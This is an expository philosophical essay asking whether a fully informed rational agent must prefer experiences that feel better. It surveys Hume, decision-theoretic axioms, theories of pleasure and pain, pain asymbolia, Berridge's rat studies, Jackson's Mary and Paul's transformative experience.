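# Whether knowledge of hedonic value determines rational preferences

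## The claim and the terms needed to state it

Hedonic value is how good or bad an experience feels to the person having it. A warm bath on a cold evening usually has positive hedonic value, and a toothache has negative. Many writers also call it valence. Some philosophers, and some contributors to online forums, believe that a rational agent who fully understood hedonic value would have to care about it. For example, on this view, nobody who knew everything about valence could think that a world where everybody is happy and flourishing is worse than one where everybody is always depressed.

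In this comparison, the two worlds match in every other respect. Someone who thinks duty is very important should picture everyone doing their duty in both worlds, cheerfully in one and miserably in the other.

Philosophers who follow David Hume reject the claim. They accept that most people would choose the flourishing world, but they deny that knowledge alone could force anyone to choose it.

### Hume's position

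Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, wrote that a person does not go against reason by preferring "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". He said the same of someone who chooses his own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the least uneasiness, and of someone who prefers what he acknowledges to be his lesser good to his greater. The last case bears most directly on hedonic value, because the person in it knows which good is greater.

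Hume argued that we use the understanding in two ways, to trace relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and to learn from experience what causes what. Neither use is enough to move anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts to learn what sum will pay his debt. Learning that one thing causes another cannot move a person who is indifferent to both. Hume inferred that reason cannot oppose a passion either, since only a contrary impulse can hold back an impulse, and reason produces none. This is the sense in which he called reason the "slave of the passions".

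Hume supported the conclusion by arguing that passions, unlike beliefs, do not represent anything and so cannot contradict the facts. A man's anger no more refers to another object than his thirst or height does. Hume thought people could call a passion unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist or leads someone to choose means that will not achieve the end. In both cases, the fault is in the judgment. For example, a man who longs for a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent will stop longing for it once a friend convinces him that it does not.

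Hume thought it obvious that the prospect of pleasure or pain produces attraction or aversion. He argued that philosophers credit reason with motivating people because some passions, including a general appetite for good and aversion to evil, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. A follower of Hume can therefore agree that practically every well-informed person would choose the flourishing world, and attribute this to a calm passion that practically everyone has. The dispute concerns an agent who has all the knowledge but lacks the passion.

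### Outcomes, preferences and utility

An outcome is a description of how things turn out, and it has to cover everything the agent might care about. In an example from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Emily is buying a mug. She is undecided between a red one and a blue one, and picks the red more or less arbitrarily. Someone then offers her £1 to swap it for the blue one, and she refuses. Her choices look inconsistent if the outcomes record only which mug she ends up with, but not if they also record whether she has given up something that was already hers. Outcomes that differ in hedonic value will often differ in other ways that matter to the agent too, and an argument about hedonic value has to distinguish those differences from the hedonic one.

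A preference is an agent's ranking of one outcome above another, with or without a feeling of wanting. Someone who gets up early out of duty, despite strongly wanting to stay in bed, prefers getting up in this sense. An agent who ranks two outcomes equally is indifferent between them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists understand a preference as a judgment that explains what the agent chooses, while many economists identify it with the choices themselves or with dispositions to make them.

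The word "utility" has changed its meaning. The classic utilitarians, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, used it for pleasure or happiness. Contemporary decision theorists typically use it for a measure of preference, on which an outcome has higher utility for an agent if the agent prefers it. In the older sense, the claim that rational agents maximise expected utility would mean that rational agents pursue pleasure. In the modern sense, a mother who knowingly takes on hardship for her children, or a soldier who chooses a painful death to save his comrades, can be maximising utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives as a reason for the change that there may be no good at all which rationality requires people to seek. From here on, "utility" has only the modern sense.

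### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Numbers for utility would be of little use if they recorded only the order of an agent's preferences. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get more out of them by looking at preferences between lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. Their theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, rests on four conditions:

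- Completeness: of any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, it ranks C at least as high as A.
- Continuity: if B stands between A and C in the agent's ranking, there is some lottery between A and C that the agent ranks level with B.
- Independence: if the agent ranks B at least as high as A, it still does so when each becomes one prize in a lottery, at the same odds and with the same alternative prize.

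The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* also lists the condition that the agent is indifferent between lotteries that give the same final prizes with the same probabilities, however many stages the lotteries have. Other presentations build this into the set-up.

Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1. To find the utility of Bangkok, we offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two cities, and adjust the odds until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, the utility of Bangkok is (1/4 × 0) + (3/4 × 1) = 3/4. The end points are arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be at 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

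Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this works for all of an agent's preferences over lotteries if and only if those preferences meet the conditions. A utility function then assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected number. The function describes only that agent and is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Two travellers could share every preference about the three cities even if the options range from terrible to wonderful for one of them and only between bad and quite bad for the other. Adding their utilities together requires a further assumption.

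All four conditions have critics. Completeness, for instance, requires an agent to be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty, and it is doubtful that rationality demands this. Many people would refuse any gamble between death and a gain of $10, which seems to count against Continuity. But the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, despite the small risk of being killed. The usual defence of Transitivity is the money pump argument, in which an agent swaps A for B and B for C, then pays to swap C for A, and so ends up with A again and less money.

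None of the conditions mentions any particular outcome. An agent who ranked toothache above a warm bath could satisfy all of them.

### Structural and substantive requirements

Philosophers distinguish structural from substantive requirements of rationality. A structural requirement concerns how an agent's attitudes fit together, whatever those attitudes are about. A substantive requirement concerns whether the agent responds to the reasons it has, and it can require the agent to prefer one particular thing to another. Fogal and Worsnip, in *Which Reasons?*, describe this as a contrast between coherence and reasonableness.

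Examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) illustrate the difference. Somebody who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is incoherent, and an observer can see this without knowing what A, B and C stand for. Somebody who stakes his life savings on a horse race may be coherent. To call him irrational, an observer has to judge that he had strong reasons against the bet, which depends on his circumstances and what he knew. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require coherence, as in the first example, whereas a requirement to prefer experiences that feel better seems to concern a person's reasons, as in the second.

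Philosophers disagree about whether both kinds of requirement should be called requirements of rationality. John Broome, among others, uses the word only for coherence. He does not deny that people have reasons or that they ought to follow them, but he would not call someone irrational merely for failing to do so. This usage is much less popular in epistemology, where most philosophers consider it irrational to believe something against the evidence.

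The dispute over what "rationality" means is partly verbal, but it changes what a defender of the claim has to prove. If rationality includes responding to reasons, it may be enough to show that an agent who prefers the worse experience is ignoring a good reason. If rationality is only coherence, the defender must show that such an agent is in some way inconsistent.

### Three strengths of the claim

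People who say that a rational agent must care about hedonic value may mean at least three different things:

- The non-indifference claim: a fully informed rational agent is not indifferent among all outcomes that differ in hedonic value.
- The other-things-equal claim: of two outcomes alike in all but hedonic value, a fully informed rational agent prefers the one that feels better.
- The total claim: a fully informed rational agent ranks all options by their expected total hedonic value.

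Suppose a patient has an operation with two possible outcomes. In outcome A, the anaesthetic works and she feels nothing. In outcome B, the drug paralyses her without dulling the pain, and she forgets it afterwards. The operation is equally successful in both outcomes, and nobody ever finds out about the pain in B. The hedonic value of the operation is 0 in A and −10 in B.

An agent who prefers B satisfies the non-indifference claim, even though that preference is perverse. So does an agent who is indifferent between A and B, as long as it has a preference between some other two outcomes that differ in hedonic value. That preference need not depend on how anyone feels. An agent who cared only about stamps would satisfy the claim, since outcomes that differ in hedonic value can also differ in stamps. The claim excludes only an agent who is indifferent between all outcomes that differ in hedonic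 value. Even this is more than decision theorists usually require for rationality. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory includes an axiom that the agent is not indifferent between all its options, which Savage needed to infer an agent's beliefs from its preferences. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this axiom as arguably not a requirement of rationality.

The other-things-equal claim is more demanding because it requires the agent to prefer A. But suppose the surgeon had promised to keep the last dose of the working anaesthetic for someone else, who turns out never to need it, and that he breaks the promise in A and keeps it in B. The broken promise doesn't affect how anybody feels, but the outcomes now differ in more than hedonic value, so the other-things-equal claim leaves an agent who cares about promises free to prefer B. The total claim does not allow this, because A's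 total of 0 is still more than B's −10.

The total claim also settles choices under risk. Suppose one anaesthetic leaves the patient at 0 half the time and at −10 otherwise, while a weaker drug always leaves her at −4. The expected values are −5 and −4, so the total claim requires the agent to prefer the weaker drug. An agent who preferred to gamble on complete relief would violate the total claim but could still satisfy the other-things-equal claim.

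An agent who satisfies the total claim also satisfies the other-things-equal claim, and an agent who satisfies the other-things-equal claim also satisfies the non-indifference claim, as long as its options include at least one pair like the original A and B. An objection to the total claim therefore need not apply to the weaker ones. The statement about the two worlds is closest to the other-things-equal claim, but taken literally it is weaker, because it rules out thinking the flourishing world worse but allows thinking the two worlds equally good.

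### The argument in five premises

The case for the other-things-equal claim has five premises:

1. Some experiences feel better than others.
2. An agent can fully know this.
3. To know it is to know a reason for preferring the better experience.
4. A rational agent's preferences follow the reasons it recognises.
5. This holds whoever has the experience.

Premises 1 and 2 concern the agent's knowledge. There has to be a fact about how the operation feels in A and in B, and the agent has to be able to grasp it fully. Grasping it may require acquaintance, which is knowing an experience by having had it, or only knowing facts about the experience.

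Premise 3 is a substantive judgment that the knowledge provides a reason, meaning a consideration that counts in favour of a preference. Premise 4 looks more like a structural requirement. Many philosophers think it incoherent to believe that one ought to do something and yet not intend to do it, and premise 4 applies a similar requirement to preferences. Together, the two premises let a defender reply to philosophers who equate rationality with coherence that an agent who prefers B recognises a reason to prefer A and no reason against it, and so goes against its own view.

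Without premise 5, the argument would apply only to the agent's own experiences. It would show which operation the patient should prefer for herself, but it would allow a stranger to be indifferent.

If all five premises are true, a fully informed rational agent prefers A to B, because the outcomes differ only in hedonic value and no competing reason can arise. The total claim also requires that no other reason ever outweighs hedonic value, that reasons based on hedonic value grow in proportion to the amount of good feeling and its probability, and that these reasons add up across different people.

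Hume's man prefers his acknowledged lesser good to his greater one. Both goods are his own, so the case doesn't depend on premise 5. A Humean who applies the case to hedonic value can grant the knowledge in premises 1 and 2, but must then deny either that knowing an experience to feel better is knowing a reason to prefer it, or that a rational agent's preferences have to follow the reasons it recognises.

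## What pleasure and pain are, and whether preference is part of them

Hardly anyone denies premise 1. Even a follower of Hume can accept that a warm bath feels better than a toothache. But philosophers disagree about why it does. Some think the bath feels good regardless of what the bather wants. Others think it feels good because the bather wants to be having the sensation. If the second view is right, hedonic value already includes something close to a preference, and it may seem that nobody could know about pleasure and be indifferent to it.

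### Felt-quality theories

On a felt-quality theory, an experience is a pleasure or a pain because of how it feels. In the simplest version, pleasure is one distinctive feeling that baths, strawberries and crosswords all cause. G. E. Moore held this view in 1903. He thought pleasure was indefinable and that the same thing was present in every pleasure, whatever its kind or degree.

The main difficulty, which philosophers call the heterogeneity problem, is that pleasures and pains vary so much in how they feel. Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, finds no one feeling shared by a massage, the taste of a freshly opened beer and the smell of baking bread. Aydede (2014), in *How to Unify Theories of Sensory Pleasure*, points out that a pinprick on the toe feels almost nothing like the ache of having overeaten.

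Many felt-quality theorists answer that pleasantness is a hedonic tone, an aspect of many different feelings rather than a separate feeling that accompanies them. Shelly Kagan compared it to loudness, since we can rank a symphony, falling rain and birdsong by volume even though they have no sound in common. Roger Crisp compared it to colour. Red things and blue things are all coloured, but nobody can find a colour in them besides the red or the blue.

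The best argument for felt-quality theories is that pleasures seem to feel good. Aydede and Fulkerson (2019), in *Reasons and Theories of Sensory Affect*, consider it a truism that pains are unpleasant experiences, which anyone with the relevant concepts could confirm by introspection. Opponents also appeal to introspection, but report finding no common quality. Aydede and Fulkerson doubt that introspection can settle the dispute, since the two sides disagree about what it reveals.

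Felt-quality theorists also have to explain why pleasure and displeasure are opposites. As Heathwood says, middle C on a piano is not the opposite of F sharp on a banjo, and it is unclear what could make one sensation the opposite of another. A hedonic tone theorist can reply that pleasure and displeasure lie on a single scale. In an example from *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, someone enjoys the first four slices of bread, feels neutral about the fifth and sixth, and finds it painful to force down any more after the seventh. The reply is plausible, but it weakens the comparison with loudness, since no sound is quieter than silence.

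### Heathwood's attitude theory

On an attitude theory, an experience is pleasant because its subject likes or wants it. Heathwood defends an attitude theory of sensory pleasure. He starts from the rough idea that a sensation is a pleasure if the person feeling it wants to be feeling it, and corrects that idea to reach his definition.

For Heathwood, a desire makes a sensation pleasant only if the person wants the sensation for its own sake. Someone who cleans a cut with rubbing alcohol may want to feel the sting because it shows that the alcohol is working, but the sting is not a pleasure. The desire must also occur at the same time as the sensation. A man who loved a sugary cereal as a child may long to taste it again and then find it far too sweet. His earlier longing doesn't make the taste pleasant. Finally, the desire must be about that very sensation, and the person must be directly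 aware of it. This excludes someone who wishes he were smelling roses while he is smelling them without noticing.

On Heathwood's final definition, a sensation is pleasant at a time if and only if its subject then wants that particular sensation, for its own sake, to be occurring. It is unpleasant if the subject wants, in the same way, for it not to be occurring. Heathwood first considered defining pain like this, but a mild itch is unwanted without being painful. He argues that unpleasantness is what matters morally anyway, since someone who used only itchy jumpers, rotten food and near-drowning, and carefully avoided causing pain in the strict sense, would still be a torturer.

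The best argument for this theory is how much it explains. It explains how a massage and a beer can both be pleasant without feeling alike, since people have the same attitude to both. It also explains why pleasure and displeasure are opposites, since wanting something to occur is the opposite of wanting it not to.

"Desire" here means any kind of favouring, including favouring something one already has. It differs from preference, since the person cleaning the cut wants the sting, considered by itself, to stop but still prefers to clean the cut.

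Critics have looked for sensations that people want for their own sake but do not enjoy. Fred Feldman imagined a scientist who makes himself dizzy for research and comes to want the dizziness for its own sake, though it never becomes pleasant. Heathwood replies that if the scientist is attracted to the feeling for no further reason, then he likes it, and it is pleasant for him. We resist this because most of us hate being dizzy, but our dislike is no evidence about the scientist's pleasure. Heathwood enjoys spicy food, for example, even though his mother hates it.

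Wayne Sumner's example of somebody who finds pins and needles interesting is harder to answer. According to Heathwood, a person who can give a reason such as "it's interesting" does not want the sensation for its own sake. But people also say that they want a sensation because it is pleasant, and by the same test they would not want pleasures for their own sake either. Heathwood has to interpret this answer as "I want it because I will want it when I have it", but somebody who rejects his theory has no reason to accept that interpretation. He thinks his theory is worth accepting even though, as he concedes, it implies that the beer is pleasant at the moment of tasting because the drinker wants the taste, while most people would say that the drinker wants the taste because it is pleasant.

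Aydede also objects that a creature can want a particular sensation to continue only if it can think about its own sensations, and many animals and young infants that feel pleasure presumably cannot. Heathwood had said that animals capable of pleasure also have desires, such as a rat's desire for cheese. Aydede replies that a rat can want cheese without wanting anything about its own taste sensations.

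Pallies (2025), in *Hedonic Subjectivism*, describes two violinists who both prefer an attentive audience to an inattentive one. One is a beginner who would be delighted by attention but expects to be ignored. The other is a diva who takes attention for granted and would be wretched without it. The example shows that we cannot infer how good or bad an outcome would feel to someone from how they rank it. It doesn't refute Heathwood, whose theory concerns attitudes to sensations, not to audiences.

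### Aydede's account

Aydede tries to keep what is right in both theories. He thinks pleasantness is something we feel, but as a way of having a sensation rather than as a further sensation. He compares it to the speed of a dance. People can dance a waltz or a tango fast or slowly. We can't observe the speed apart from the dance, but we can see that a fast waltz and a fast tango have something in common. In the same way, the taste of a strawberry and the feel of a massage can have pleasantness in common.

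Aydede then explains this way of having a sensation as a way of processing information from the senses. The processing inclines the creature towards more or less of the stimulus, prepares its body to act, and affects what it learns. The creature is unaware of most of this processing, but feels the result as a pull towards the taste or away from the pain. Feeling pleasure does not require thinking about one's own sensations, so infants and rats can feel it.

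Aydede and Fulkerson give the example of Sally, who burns her finger on a hot pan. She snatches her hand away and looks for cold water, and she also wants the pain itself to stop. They hold that the painfulness moves her to do these things without any additional desire. Like Heathwood, they take motivation to be part of the unpleasantness, but they don't think it is a desire in the ordinary sense.

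The account's weakness is that Aydede leaves most of the details to neuroscience. He describes the processing as a collection of functions. There is evidence that these functions can occur separately, and if they can, he will need to say which of them make an experience pleasant.

### Pain that does not bother people

Pain asymbolia is a rare condition, usually caused by damage in or near the insula, a part of the brain. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel first described it in 1928. Patients smile or laugh when a doctor pricks them hard enough to draw blood, and often offer another part of the body to be pricked.

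Griffith and Kind (2023), in *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain*, describe a 1988 study by Marcelo Berthier and colleagues as the most careful study of pain asymbolia. Six patients met the researchers' criteria. The researchers applied heat and heavy pressure, squeezed the patients' calves and Achilles tendons, pricked and pinched them, and threatened them with slaps, punches and needles to the eyes. The patients flinched little or not at all. None got angry, and some laughed.

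In three of these patients, the researchers also measured the levels at which a stimulus became painful and intolerable. The patients called it painful at 5.1 milliamps on average and five healthy people at 3.9, which was not a significant difference. But the gap between the painful and intolerable levels was over 600 per cent greater in the patients. With so few people, the similar pain thresholds are weak evidence that the patients' sense of pain was normal, though the difference in the gap is too large to dismiss so easily.

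The philosopher Nikola Grahek concluded that these patients feel the sensation of pain but not its unpleasantness. Klein, in *What pain asymbolia really shows*, attributes their indifference to the loss of a general capacity to care about their bodies, rather than to anything missing from their pains. In his view, pain is a command from the body, such as "keep weight off that ankle", and an asymbolic patient is like someone who hears a policeman shout "Stop!" and doesn't realise the order is meant for him. The patients are also indifferent to threats they can see or hear, which counts in Klein's favour, as Bain (2014) notes in *Pains that Don't Hurt*.

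Griffith and Kind doubt that these patients feel pain at all. One of Schilder and Stengel's patients said that a prick hurt, but that she didn't know what it was and maybe her heart hurt. Two patients in a later study remembered the doctors inflicting pain but said they had not felt it, and two in another denied that a pin hurt even when it drew blood. Many of the patients also had trouble understanding or producing speech. Griffith and Kind add that Grahek's position is inconsistent if unpleasantness is an essential part of pain, because a state without it would then not be pain.

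Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, reply that some of the patients had no language problems and did call their experiences pain. Others may have been confused because the experience was so unlike the pain they remembered, and any who never reported pain may have been misdiagnosed. Duval and Klein also argue that an experience can lack a typical part of pain and still be pain, just as someone without kidneys who lives on dialysis is still human.

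Reports from patients on morphine are much more common. They often say that the pain is still there but no longer moves them. Duval and Klein acknowledge that the effect is brief, hard to study ethically, and known only from heavily drugged people. Aydede's (2000) *An analysis of pleasure vis-à-vis pain* cites these reports, and similar ones from lobotomy patients, as evidence that the distress of pain is separable from the sensation.

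Even if all these reports are accurate, they show only that a person can have the sensation of pain without minding it, not that a person can have an unpleasant experience without minding it. Heathwood would say that because the patient is not averse to the sensation, it isn't unpleasant. A felt-quality theorist can say that it has lost its unpleasant tone. On either view its hedonic value is about zero, so a patient who is indifferent to it is not indifferent to anything bad. The patient would be indifferent to something bad if the pain stayed unpleasant and the patient no longer cared, which is how Bain interprets Klein. But no test given to these patients distinguishes an unpleasant pain they don't care about from a pain that isn't unpleasant.

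### "Liking" and "wanting" in rats

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues have tried to measure pleasure and motivation separately. They measure what they call "liking" by running a liquid into a rat's mouth and filming its reactions. Sugar makes the rat lick its lips and paws, and bitter quinine makes it gape and shake its head. Human babies react in similar ways. The rat does not have to do anything to get the liquid, so its reactions do not depend on its willingness to seek food. They measure "wanting" by recording how much the rat eats, or how hard it will work.

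In experiments published in 1998, Berridge and Terry Robinson gave rats a toxin that kills the neurons that release dopamine. The worst-affected rats lost about 99 per cent of the dopamine in the brain regions studied. They stopped eating and drinking, and the researchers had to feed them by tube. Yet they reacted to the taste of sugar just as positively as healthy rats.

Cindy Wyvell and Berridge found the reverse in 2000. They trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets and, in separate sessions, to associate a light with pellets. They then injected amphetamine, which raises dopamine, into the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. When the light came on, these rats pressed the lever much more than they did without the drug, although no pellets came. The drug did not make them react more positively to the taste of sugar.

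These results count against any theory on which enjoying something is the same thing as being driven to get more of it. It is less clear that they count against Heathwood's theory, which requires only that the rat favour the taste of the sugar in its mouth. A rat that will not cross its cage for food might still do that. The "wanting" in these experiments is also a pull that a cue can set off, not a preference. The "liking" reactions may not show pleasure, since rats produce them even after surgeons have cut off the brainstem from the rest of the brain.

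The results are harder to reconcile with Aydede's account of pleasantness, which included both the pull towards a stimulus and the preparation for action. Aydede and Fulkerson accept that the mechanisms for computing a reward's value, learning from it and acting on it can operate separately, and they treat their list of functions as provisional. But if a rat can enjoy sugar without being moved to seek it, that kind of motivation cannot be an essential part of its pleasure.

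### Mad pain

In *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980), the philosopher David Lewis imagined a man whose pain feels just like ours but has quite different causes and effects. Moderate exercise on an empty stomach causes the pain, which turns his mind to mathematics and makes him cross his legs and snap his fingers. He doesn't groan, and he has no inclination to prevent the pain or make it stop.

An asymbolic patient's experience may well feel different from ordinary pain, but Lewis stipulates that his madman's feels the same. If the case is possible, someone could have the whole feeling of pain without the motivation. Heathwood has to deny that the case is possible, at least if the feeling includes unpleasantness, because on his theory a sensation is unpleasant only to someone who is averse to it.

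Lewis thought that a madman could be in pain without groaning or seeking relief, and also that pain is the state with the usual causes and effects of pain. He reconciled these claims by taking the usual effects to be those in the population as a whole. The madman is in pain because he is in the state that makes human beings in general groan and seek relief. On this view, pain and motivation are connected only in typical members of a species. An argument about every rational agent would need a connection that holds without exception.

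### The dilemma

Recall the patient whose anaesthetic fails to dull the pain, so that the operation has a hedonic value of −10 for her.

If Heathwood is right, this is because, during the operation, she is strongly averse to what she is feeling. The link between hedonic value and her attitude is then guaranteed by definition, not by a rule that an irrational person might break. But it covers only the patient's attitude, during the operation, to that sensation. The surgeon who learns of her pain learns that she wants it to stop, but he need not come to want this himself. On Heathwood's definition he could not share her attitude, because it requires direct awareness of a particular sensation, and the sensation is hers. When the patient chose her anaesthetic the day before, she was not having the sensation either. She knew only that she would be averse to it later.

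Attitude theorists can reply that people normally take such knowledge into account. Heathwood says that someone may want to go for a beer because he expects to want the taste once he has it. They could add that rational people give weight to their future desires, or that anyone's desires give everyone reasons. Both principles may be true, but neither follows from the attitude theory of pleasure, and Hume would deny that either is a requirement of reason.

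On a felt-quality theory, the patient's pain is bad for her because of how it feels, and the surgeon can know how it feels without reference to what she wants. He therefore knows a fact about hedonic value that isn't just a fact about her attitudes. But the theory doesn't guarantee that knowing this fact will move anyone. Aydede lists this as a standard objection, since a mere quality of experience would seem to motivate people reliably at best, not as a matter of necessity.

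This need not trouble a felt-quality theorist, because the claim is about rational agents. Lewis's madman might feel pain and be irrational because it doesn't move him. Some felt-quality theorists, such as Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, go further and hold that pleasure is felt goodness, so anyone who knows the feeling already knows something in its favour. On either view, premises 3 and 4 have to supply the argument that leads from the feeling to a preference.

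Aydede's account makes the pull part of the feeling, but this does not by itself avoid the dilemma, because only the creature whose senses are at work feels the pull. The surgeon could learn everything about how the patient's brain processes the signals from the incision without his own brain processing anything in that way. He would feel the pull only if understanding her pain meant undergoing something like it himself.

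## What full knowledge of an experience would be

Premise 2 is that an agent can fully know that one experience feels better than another. A surgeon who has never felt anything like his patient's pain may still know many facts about it. Whether he fully knows the pain depends on whether full knowledge also requires acquaintance with it.

### Mary

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson described a scientist called Mary who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about colour vision from a black-and-white television. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* explains, people who use the example infer from this that the complete physical truth about the world is not the whole truth.

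Mørch's *Phenomenal Knowledge Why* retells the story with pain. In this version, Mary was born unable to feel bodily pain. She knows everything about the physiology of pain. She works out a cure for her condition, takes it, and then burns her hand.

Philosophers disagree about what Mary gains. Jackson originally thought she learns a new fact. Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis thought she gains only abilities, such as the ability to recognise, remember and imagine the experience. Others, including Brian Loar and David Papineau, think she acquires a new way of thinking about a physical fact she already knew. In *What Acquaintance Teaches*, Grzankowski and Tye try to explain what she gains by her new acquaintance with red. Jackson later changed his mind. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he denied that his earlier reflections on how little we may know of the world's intrinsic nature give any reason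 to think Mary learns something new about how things are.

Which answer is right affects the claim about rational agents. If Mary gains only abilities when she burns her hand, she already had all the information before the burn. She could have been fully informed and still seen nothing in pain to care about, which would make the claim false of her, or at least much less plausible. A defender of the claim should therefore say that full knowledge includes whatever Mary gains from the burn, even if it isn't a fact.

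### Kahane's normative knowledge argument

Kahane (2009), in *Feeling pain for the very first time*, argues that someone in Mary's position also gains normative knowledge, meaning knowledge of what is good or bad or of what there is reason to do. He uses this against internalism about reasons, the view that a person has a reason to do something only if it connects in the right way with what she already wants. We can set out the argument like this:

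1. Before her first pain, Mary can know every fact about pain that people can know without feeling it, including what they want and do when they feel it.
2. When she first feels pain, she learns that it is bad and that there is reason to avoid it.
3. If internalism were true, this reason would depend on facts about desires, which she could have known already.
4. So internalism is false.

Kahane thinks other theories that derive value from people's attitudes face a similar difficulty.

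An internalist may object to step 3 that the burn gives Mary a new desire for the pain to stop, and so a new reason. She didn't know about the reason before because she didn't have it. A defender of the argument can answer that Mary also seems to learn why the patients in her textbooks had reason to avoid their pain. But the internalist can say that she already knew this, since she had read what the patients wanted, and that she has learned from the burn only what their pain was like.

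The argument therefore depends on step 2, and on whether Mary learns that pain is bad or only what it is like. Lee, in *Metaethical Experientialism*, agrees with Kahane. He holds that anyone who knows what extreme pain feels like is in a position to know that it is bad. Having a purely functional concept of pain, such as "the state that makes people withdraw and cry out", arguably wouldn't be enough, and neither would knowing which brain state the pain is. He recommends that anyone who doubts this press a hand against a hot skillet for several seconds and reconsider, though he accepts that this may not persuade a determined sceptic.

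Lee also describes a "hedonic invert", someone whose pains hurt as much as anyone's but who concludes from them that pain is good. Philosophers have argued that an ideally rational person could hold other very strange moral beliefs, such as that killing for fun is permissible, but Lee knows of none who has argued that such a person could be a hedonic invert. Lee explains this by arguing that the invert's own experience justifies the belief that pain is bad, yet the invert concludes the opposite from it.

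This is some evidence for step 2, but a follower of Hume can offer another explanation. Practically everyone hates pain and so will find the invert baffling. The invert also differs from the agent the claim concerns, Hume's man, who can believe that pain is bad and still prefer it or not care. Lee also leaves open whether the badness of something gives anyone a reason to prevent it, so even if he is right, Mary may learn less than step 2 requires.

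Someone who accepts an attitude theory of pleasure and pain might say that Mary learns only that she dislikes what she is feeling. But as Kahane argues in *Pain, dislike and experience* (2009), even if pain is bad only when its subject dislikes it, it doesn't follow that the dislike makes it bad. The badness could still be due to how the pain feels.

Another reply is that there are no normative facts for Mary to learn. David Chalmers thought that we can deny that moral facts exist if we have to, whereas our own experiences force themselves on us. Kahane answered that the badness of pain seems to force itself on us too, through an experience. Mørch points out that a critic could still explain this appearance without normative facts. For example, the burn might give Mary a new ability to express aversion, so that when she says "this is bad" she isn't reporting a discovery.

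Mørch's own view is that Mary learns why people do in fact try to avoid pain. Mørch compares Mary with Maya, who has never felt pain or heard that people avoid it. According to Mørch, when Maya steps on a sharp nail, she can predict at once, without observing anyone's behaviour, that she and everyone else will try to avoid this feeling unless they have some other motive. Nobody can predict a law of physics after a single encounter. Mørch allows exceptions for people who believe they can do nothing about their pain, and for imaginary creatures that have experiences but never try to do anything.

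Mørch's view is compatible with Kahane's, but a follower of Hume could accept Mørch's without accepting Kahane's, since Hume agreed that the prospect of pain produces aversion. If Mary learns only how that prospect produces aversion, she has learned something about human motivation, and someone who lacked that motivation could learn the same thing without being irrational.

### Choosing an experience before having it

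Mary's case also raises a practical problem, since people often have to decide whether to have an experience of a kind they have never had. In her book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches somebody something she could not have learned without it. Tasting a new fruit is one example, and Paul thinks having a first child is another. Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, sets out Paul's argument in nine steps, which come to this:

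1. Some decisions are about whether to have an experience of this kind.
2. A decision is rational only if the preferences behind it are rational, and those preferences are rational only if they rest on information about the outcomes.
3. People normally get this information by imagining what each outcome would be like for them.
4. Nobody can do this properly for an experience that only the experience itself can teach.
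5. People can form rational preferences in other ways, for instance by relying on what others tell them, but those preferences are inauthentic and alienate them from their own choices.

Paul concludes that nobody can make these decisions both rationally and authentically.

Friedman has some sympathy with the idea that preferences should be informed. If an ice-cream maker launches two flavours called Abracadabra and Zoolander, and Friedman prefers one without knowing what is in either, something seems wrong with her preference. She compares this to how someone who ends up with coherent beliefs after a rock hits him on the head seems less rational than someone who reached the same beliefs by following the evidence. But decision theory doesn't require preferences to be informed. It is a theory of how to act on preferences, perhaps only coherent ones, regardless of where they came from.

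Friedman also doubts that people need as much information as Paul thinks. Someone who has never had a child doesn't know exactly what it will feel like, but may have a good rough idea, and may also know a good deal about the cost and the moral considerations. Paul herself seems to accept that a person can rationally prefer not to be mauled by a shark, though hardly anyone knows exactly what that would feel like. Nobody takes seriously the possibility that being mauled would turn out to be ecstatic, and Friedman asks why similar doubts should count for more when the decision is about having a child.

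The blog post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* gives a different reply, which treats not knowing how an experience will feel as ordinary uncertainty. Suppose you can enter a room where someone will either give you £5 or take £5 from you. You don't know which, so you don't know what utility entering would have. But you can treat the two results as possible states of the world and assign each a probability. If you think them equally likely and value each pound equally, the expected utility of entering is 0, the same as staying outside.

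Tasting Vegemite, the salty yeast spread, is more difficult because you may be unable to list the possible tastes, let alone say how much you would like each one. The solution is to assign probabilities directly to the possible utilities. The value of an act A is then

V(A) = Σ u × p(my utility for A is u),

where the sum runs over every utility u that A might have. In the example from the post, you know only that your utility for tasting Vegemite is −100, −50, 10, 20 or 30, and you give each a probability of 1/5. The expected utility is then (−100 − 50 + 10 + 20 + 30)/5 = −18. If refusing has a utility of 0, you should refuse. The probabilities can also take account of what other people report, including the chance that parents exaggerate how glad they are to have had children.

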